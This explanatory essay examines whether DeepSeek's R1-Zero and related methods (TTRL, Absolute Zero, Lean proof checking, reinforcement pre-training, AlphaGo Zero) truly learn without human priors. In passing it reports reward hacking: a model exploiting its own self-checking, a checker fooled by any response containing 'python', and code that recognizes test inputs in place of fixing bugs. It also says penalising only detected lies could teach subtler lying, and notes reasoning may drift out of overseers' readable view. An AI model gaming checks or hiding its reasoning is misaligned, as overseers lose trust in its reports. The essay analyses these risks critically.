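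A generator can produce millions of problems, but they all follow a pattern set by a person, who chose the kind of puzzle, the range of the numbers and the allowed operations. Variety is therefore harder to automate than quantity, and Absolute Zero was partly an attempt to have the model supply that variety.

He and colleagues also tried having the model check its own Countdown answers by prompting it to say whether each was correct. At about step 200, the model began to exploit its own checking and the rewards became less accurate, but their accuracy then recovered and the model kept getting better at the puzzles. It did much better than it did with a reward for low uncertainty. But self-checking can still depend on how a person words the prompt. The untrained base model could check answers properly with only one of the two prompts that the researchers wrote, while a version trained to follow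 instructions could use either.

### Proof checkers

A proof assistant such as Lean can supply the reward for formal proofs, so training could include some of the mathematics that DeepSeek left out of R1-Zero's problem set. Checking a proof takes seconds, even if finding it took weeks. He et al. point out that such a checker stays equally reliable as the model improves, unlike a vote or a confidence score.

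Lean guarantees that a proof follows from its axioms, the statements it accepts without proof. People chose those axioms, including the axiom of choice, which most mathematics in Lean relies on but some mathematicians reject. People also write the definitions and decide which statements are worth proving.

Translating a problem into Lean is the most likely source of mistakes. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. The statement that (n − 1) + 1 = n for every natural number n is true in ordinary arithmetic, but a careless translation makes it false, because the left side equals 1 when n = 0. Other mistakes make a problem too easy. If the translated conditions contradict each other, anything follows from them, so a two-line proof of a supposedly hard theorem earns full reward.

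Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trained on millions of problems that a program had translated into formal language. This removes the human translator, but the translations can still be wrong. Lean, the proof checker, can't detect some of these errors because it checks only whether a proof of the formal statement is valid. Somebody else has to check whether that statement matches the original problem.

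### The next word as the answer

Any text can also serve as an answer key. Dong and colleagues rewarded a model for correctly predicting the next token in a passage, a method they call reinforcement pre-training.

In one example, a sentence begins "Electric force grows with charge" and continues with "size and decreases". A prediction earns a reward of 1 if it matches the beginning of the real continuation and stops at the end of a token. "Size" or "size and" would earn 1, but "magnitude" would earn 0, although it means much the same thing as "size".

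The researchers used a small model to find the tokens in the text that were hard to predict, and trained their 14-billion-parameter model only on those. The trained model predicted 45.1% of tokens correctly on the easiest of three test sets. The starting model got 41.6% with ordinary prediction and only 3.3% when it reasoned first. After a further round of reinforcement learning with ordinary reference answers, the trained model scored 58.3% on real problems, compared with 52.7% for a model that had skipped the next-token stage.

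Nobody had to write questions or mark answers for this method, but every reference answer was text that a person had chosen to write. The text came from 4,428 competition problems and their solutions, so the model was rewarded for predicting human-written solutions, which R1-Zero was meant to do without. Unlike in ordinary fine-tuning, the model had to find its own reasoning for each prediction. In principle the method could use any text, and other texts would favour other ways of writing.

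### Which parts people still fix

The table compares these methods on the six parts of the reward formula. "People" marks a part that people set before training, even if a program then applies it.

| Method | Problems (D) | Reference answers (a*) | Extraction (E) | Matching (M) | Template (T) | Format check (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | People | People; some computed | People | People | People | People |
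| TTRL | People | The model's vote | People | People | People | Not used |
| Intuitor | People | Not used | Not used | Replaced by a confidence formula that people chose | People | Not used |
| Absolute Zero | The model, within three types people chose | Python interpreter | People | People | People | People |
| R-Zero | The challenger model | The solver's vote | People | People | People | People, if used |
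| Procedural generators | A program people wrote | Computed, or replaced by a rule | People | People | People | People, if used |
| Lean | People, sometimes with machine translation | Not used | People | Lean's rules and axioms, which people chose | People | People, if used |
| Reinforcement pre-training | Human text, cut at points a model picks | The next words of that text | People | People | People | Not used |

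## Is choosing a task the same as supplying a human prior?

People still choose something in every one of these methods, even if it is only a programming language or the axioms of a proof checker. Calling that choice a human prior is an odd use of the word, because deciding what counts as a problem or a solution doesn't show a model how to solve the problem. If the word is used that broadly, no outcome reward can be free of human priors, since somebody always makes those decisions.

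### The argument and its premises

The case against R1-Zero's independence goes like this:

1. R1-Zero's reward depends only on its problems, its reference answers, the rules for extracting and matching answers, and the required layout.
2. People chose each of these when they could have chosen something else.
3. Other choices would have trained a different model.
4. The reward therefore encodes human choices about what counts as a problem and a solution.

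The claim about what the reward depends on is close to certain, since the reward formula has no other terms. (The template affects what the model writes and not how a program scores it, but it belongs in the argument because people fixed it too.)

There is also strong evidence that people had alternatives, because researchers have tried them. DeepSeek later trained a model on proofs. Albalak and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions that DeepSeek had kept, and Hu and colleagues used no format reward. The exception is the answer to a mathematics problem, which nobody can choose freely once the question is fixed.

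Whether other choices would have trained a different model depends on which part we change. The evidence for an effect is strongest for the problems. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, for example, a small model mastered logic puzzles only when it practised them. The evidence is weaker for the template, since a small Qwen model reached about the same score with three different templates when its questions were varied enough. Nobody has tested any of this on DeepSeek-V3-Base.

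A choice counts as a prior only if it pushes the model in a direction that somebody could have predicted, as a problem set full of Zebra puzzles does. Developers also set a random seed, the number that starts a program's random sampling. A different seed would have trained a slightly different model, but nobody can say in advance which behaviours a seed favours, so setting one doesn't count as a prior.

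With that addition, the conclusion follows, at least for the problems. But it is about problems and solutions, while DeepSeek was referring to human priors about how to reason.

### Four meanings of "human prior"

Suppose a chess coach tells a pupil to win, gives her endgames to practise, advises her to castle early, and has her write down her moves in standard notation. The coach has influenced her play in four ways, and people use "human prior" for all of them:

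- **The goal:** what counts as success
- **The range of situations:** what the learner practises on
- **The method:** how the learner goes about succeeding
- **The conventions of expression:** how the learner has to present the result

The six parts of R1-Zero's training contribute to these in different ways.

| Part | Goal | Situations | Method | Expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems (D) | Which questions matter | Main effect | Indirectly favours habits that suit contests | Chinese or English |
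| Reference answers (a*) | Main effect | – | In code, time limits rule out slow algorithms | The form of the stored answer |
| Extraction (E) | – | – | – | Where the answer has to go |
| Matching (M) | How exact an answer must be | – | – | Which forms count as equal |
| Template (T) | To solve the question, not dispute it | One question, one reply | Reason before answering | Tags |
| Format check (F) | A small extra goal | – | Some pressure to finish | Tags |

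DeepSeek's claim is about the method, and the method column has few entries, most of them weak. The argument that the reward encodes human choices rests mainly on the other three columns. Both can be right, so part of the disagreement is only about what a word means.

But people can strongly influence what a model learns without showing it a method. OpenAI trained a theorem prover for Lean on statements that people had collected by hand, without proofs. These people chose statements of graded difficulty, with the hardest similar to those in the test. The prover scored 41.2% on that test, a benchmark of olympiad problems, where the previous best was 29.3%. The people who chose the statements had worked out which easier theorems would prepare the prover for the harder ones.

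### AlphaGo Zero as a test case

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games to copy, so it makes a good test of the argument. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), David Silver and other researchers at DeepMind list the knowledge of Go that they did give it. They count anything they would have to replace for the program to learn a different game:

- The rules, including which moves are legal and when a game ends
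- A scoring system precise enough for a program, because the scores people use aren't well defined if a game stops early
- The 19 × 19 shape of the board, which the network's input matches
- The board's symmetries, which mean that rotating or reflecting a position makes no difference

AlphaGo Zero's developers also took the network's design from work on image recognition, but they gave the program no advice on play. Earlier programs had a rule against filling in one's own "eyes", the empty points that keep a group of stones alive, but AlphaGo Zero had to learn even this for itself.

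The program started with random parameters, and its longer run took about 40 days and 29 million games against itself. It then won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a similar program that had started from human games and used some hand-designed features. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that people play, and later played a new variation more often. It learned ladders, long chases that human beginners learn early, only much later in training. A program copying people probably wouldn't have learned things in that order.

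All three premises are also true of AlphaGo Zero. Its reward depended only on the rules and the scoring, people chose both, and a different game would have produced a different player. If these premises mean that R1-Zero wasn't independent of people, then AlphaGo Zero wasn't either. To make a claim specific to R1-Zero, we need to look at how the two differ.

| | AlphaGo Zero | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
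| Starting parameters | Random | Pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens |
| Start of an attempt | An empty board | A problem in Chinese or English, averaging 122 tokens in mathematics |
| What follows | Moves against itself | Reasoning in human language |
| What it can do | Make any legal move | Write any token, up to a length limit |
| What counts as success | Winning, by the same scoring rule in every game | Matching that problem's answer or passing its tests |
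| Difficulty | Rises as the opponent improves | Fixed by the problem set |
| Other human input | Board symmetries, network design | Template, tags, network design |
| Length of run | 29 million games | About 5.3 million rollouts |

People supplied one set of rules for Go, and self-play generated every position after the empty board. Each new problem for R1-Zero, however, needed its own text and its own answer or tests. Programs generated some of the puzzles, but most of the situations R1-Zero practised on started with something a person had written.

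DeepMind's definition of knowledge also works for R1-Zero. To train it on law, DeepSeek would have to replace the problems, the answers and probably the matching rule, but it could keep the template and the tags. This supports DeepSeek's description of the template as mere structure. But DeepSeek wouldn't have to replace the base model either, since it was presumably already trained on plenty of legal text, so the definition misses the largest human contribution.

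Absolute Zero, in which a model writes its own programming exercises, is closer to AlphaGo Zero because it removes most of the human-written problems. But it also starts from a pretrained model. A true counterpart to AlphaGo Zero in mathematics would have to start with random parameters and a set of axioms, and find its own theorems to prove.

### Setting a goal without teaching a method

DeepSeek's defenders can reply that setting a goal is different from prescribing a method, a distinction long used in reinforcement learning. *3.2 Goals and Rewards*, a reader's notes on a standard textbook, gives the example of a chess program, which should get +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If it also gets points for capturing pieces, it may capture pieces and lose the game.

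It is easy to supply a human prior without noticing when choosing a task. DreamerV3 is a program that learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft with no human play to copy. *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform*, a page of brief posts on the forum LessWrong, gives it as an example of a program that learned entirely by itself. A reader checked the research paper and found that DreamerV3 had earned a point for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond. That ordered list of milestones is close to a recipe for reaching the goal.

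R1-Zero had no such milestones. Its accuracy reward was the same whether the model used algebra, tried cases or guessed, so the objection succeeds against the claim that the reward taught R1-Zero how to reason. It is weaker against the claim that the whole training setup favoured some methods over others. Cheng and colleagues found, for example, that the subject a model practises affects how long its responses become.

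### Are true answers human choices?

A mathematician might object that nobody chose the answers. If DeepSeek had stored 115 as the answer to the lottery question, the correct answer would still have been 116, and the model would have learned something false.

This is right, except when the answer depends on a convention. For example, there are 5 natural numbers less than 5 if zero counts as a natural number, and 4 if it doesn't. Contest problems usually avoid such ambiguities by saying which numbers they mean.

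But people still choose which truths to ask for. There are infinitely many true statements in mathematics, and DeepSeek's set has 26,000 problems. Even if every answer in a problem set is correct, the selection can train a model to expect that every question has a short, tidy answer. The objection therefore applies to most of the mathematics answers, but not to the choice of questions.

### Is the standard too wide?

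If every human choice that favours some behaviour is a prior, then every system people build has priors, because somebody chose its goal or decided to let it run without one. We therefore learn little about R1-Zero by saying that it has priors in this sense.

This is a good objection to asking whether a system has any human priors, but not to asking which ones it has and how strong they are. A stored answer such as 116 is a few characters long, while a worked solution can take hundreds of words and specifies every step. Both favour some behaviours over others, but the worked solution does so much more strongly.

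David Silver and Richard Sutton also treat the difference as one of degree. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI should learn mainly from its own experience, but add that experience and human data aren't exact opposites. They give the example of a dog, which learns entirely from experience, including its interactions with people.

### Do weak influences wash out?

Another reply is that small human influences disappear over a long training run, because training reinforces whatever earns reward. That depends on whether those influences always push the model in the same direction.

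Suppose that each training step raises the odds of some habit by a tenth of one per cent, a rate invented for this example. Over R1-Zero's 10,400 steps, the odds would rise by a factor of

1.001¹⁰⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 33,000

A habit that started in 1 of every 10,000 rollouts would end up in about three quarters of them. If the push were equally strong but random in direction at each step, the habit's odds would typically change by only about 11% over the whole run.

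The experiments fit this pattern. Random marking errors did limited damage to Qwen models, but a checker that accepted any response containing "python" ruined a training run. A steady influence can still fade if something counteracts it or it stops. The format reward, for example, has little direct effect once every rollout has the tags.

An influence can last even if it has little effect on accuracy. If two styles of reasoning work equally well, the accuracy reward doesn't favour either, so a slight influence from the template or the problems could determine which one the model uses. Conventions of expression may therefore survive long training better than bad methods, which earn less reward.

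### Three hard cases

Suppose a multiple-choice question asks whether a virus is a living organism, a non-living particle, a bacterium or a fungus. The last two options are plainly wrong, but biologists disagree about the first two. If the answer key gives "non-living particle", a rollout with a careful argument for "living organism" gets 0 for accuracy, and one that reaches the expected option by guessing gets 1. The goal here is a human opinion, although the model is still free to weigh both sides in its reasoning.

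Silver and Sutton warn that a system trained to match experts' answers may inherit the experts' mistaken assumptions. With answers from 1,000 years ago, it might have explained physical events in terms of gods, and with answers from 300 years ago, in terms of Newton's mechanics. People replaced these explanations by running experiments, which R1-Zero couldn't do, so it had no way to show that an answer key was wrong. But its science keys held too little information to teach it a whole outlook, so at most they probably made it favour some of the views already present in its pretraining data.

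Suppose a model writes a correct proof so long and strange that no mathematician can follow it. R1-Zero would never have earned a reward for it, because its problem set had no proofs. A grading model like the one in *DeepSeekMath-V2* might reject it as incomplete. Lean would accept it if it were written in Lean's language. The proof is correct in each case, so whether it earns a reward depends only on the method of checking.

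This is the best argument that the reward encodes human choices, because what counts as a solution depends on what people know how to check. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges much the same limit. DeepSeek expects reinforcement learning to handle any task that a verifier can evaluate, however complex it is for people, but considers tasks such as writing an open challenge because a reliable reward for them is hard to build.

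The third case is a new method for an old problem. If R1-Zero had solved the lottery question in a way no person had thought of, it would have earned the same reward as for the textbook solution. Training a model to imitate worked solutions would have steered it away from the new method. DeepSeek gives this as a reason for avoiding human demonstrations, which it thinks stop a model from exploring better, non-human ways of reasoning.

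Although the model is free to use a new method, it may not find one. If the base model had a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a certain method in each rollout, the method had only about a 0.5% chance of appearing in 5.3 million rollouts. And if the textbook method already works every time, GRPO doesn't reinforce a better method over it. All correct answers get the same accuracy reward in R1-Zero's training, whereas in Go a better opening keeps earning rewards because it beats the old one.

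The reward therefore allowed R1-Zero to go beyond human methods but gave it little incentive to do so once those methods worked. Because of its pretraining, it was most likely to try human methods first.

### R1-Zero as a step away from human data

Silver and Sutton cite DeepSeek's approach as a success for replacing expert data with data the model generates itself. Sutton has held a similar view for years. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, his 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson" of AI research argues that the biggest advances come from large amounts of computation and little built-in knowledge.

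R1-Zero only partly fits the vision of Silver and Sutton, who want rewards to come from the consequences of an action in the world. They contrast this with "human prejudgement", in which an expert decides whether an action is good without seeing what it leads to. Running a program against tests is close to what they want, but comparing an answer with a stored letter is much further from it, because somebody decided which answer was right before the model responded.

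According to Physics World, Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that giving an AI what people already know doesn't answer the deepest question, which is how it can learn for itself. R1-Zero is a doubtful example of an AI learning for itself, since it had already learned so much from human text. So is AlphaProof, which Silver and Sutton also cite. It was first given about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, and then generated a hundred million more.

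In *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025), ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, describes R1-Zero as the prototype of a way to scale AI with "zero human bottlenecks", even in obtaining training data. R1-Zero scored 14% on the foundation's puzzles and R1 scored 15.8%, so the human-guided examples in R1's training seemed to make little difference there.

The bottleneck ARC Prize mainly has in mind is people labelling reasoning steps, and R1-Zero did remove that. The claim about training data is true of the rollouts but not of the problems. Someone still had to find the problems and check their answers, and this gets harder as a model improves.

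ARC Prize also limits its claim, concluding that human-labelled reasoning is unnecessary where answers are easy to verify but necessary for reasoning across a wider range of subjects. DeepSeek's scores partly support this. R1 beat R1-Zero by 87.6% to 24.7% on AlpacaEval, which compares responses to everyday requests, but lost by 71.5% to 75.8% on graduate-level science questions. The two models differ in several ways besides human-labelled reasoning, so it may not be the main cause of either result.

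Hoogland sees human priors as a temporary aid. In the pattern he describes, developers first train a system to imitate people and add reinforcement learning at the end. Later, they find a way to skip the imitation. For example, AlphaGo learned from human games, but its successors didn't need them. He expects language models to follow the same pattern, but thinks current reasoning models are still at the AlphaGo stage. That seems right even for R1-Zero, because pretraining on human text is a form of imitation.

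Some of his readers disagreed. One suggested that training may need human priors to guide the search as well as to get started, because the space of possible solutions is so large. Another thought that AlphaProof had picked up human techniques from the human-written problems it trained on, even if it found its own proofs.

Hoogland's pattern is convincing for demonstrations, but his examples don't show that every kind of human prior is temporary. AlphaGo's successors trained without human games but kept the rules and the scoring. If language models develop the same way, they may eventually train without human solutions, and perhaps without human-written problems, but people will still have to decide what counts as success.

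### What the reward doesn't cover

R1-Zero's reward defines success but not which ways of achieving it are acceptable. For example, each of DeepSeek's bug-fixing problems comes with tests that the faulty program fails. If the model can read those tests, it can write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, without fixing the bug. This would earn the same reward as a real repair, although no programmer would accept it.

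DeepSeek added some judgement of the model's behaviour when it trained R1. It collected 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe according to its guidelines, and trained a reward model on them. The reward model scored the whole response, including the reasoning. For helpfulness, DeepSeek scored only the final summary, to interfere less with how the model reasoned. Deciding what was harmful required new human judgements that the reference answers couldn't provide.

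Researchers disagree about how difficult this will be for more powerful systems. Silver and Sutton propose adjusting the reward in response to people's feedback, though they say this doesn't guarantee perfect results. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* agrees with them about where AI is heading but argues that they don't yet know how to make such systems follow instructions or care about human welfare.

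In the discussion of the same post, its author is less worried about current models. The author suggests that if a model can learn that right answers in mathematics are good, it can learn in the same way that flagrant lying and cheating are bad. But lies are harder to mark than mathematics, because a checker can compare a number with the answer key but will miss a successful lie. Punishing only the lies that the checker catches could teach a model to lie more carefully.

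The reward also doesn't require readable reasoning. DeepSeek saw R1-Zero mix languages, although ARC Prize found little incoherence when the model worked on ARC puzzles. Where the reasoning was readable, it was mostly because the model had been pretrained on human text.

Removing more human priors could make this worse. Silver and Sutton think that human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for reasoning, and that a system could find better ones through experience. They also warn that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI harder to interpret. DeepSeek similarly thinks that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond the limits of current human priors. If a model developed such reasoning, people could still check its final answers but might no longer be able to tell how it reached them.
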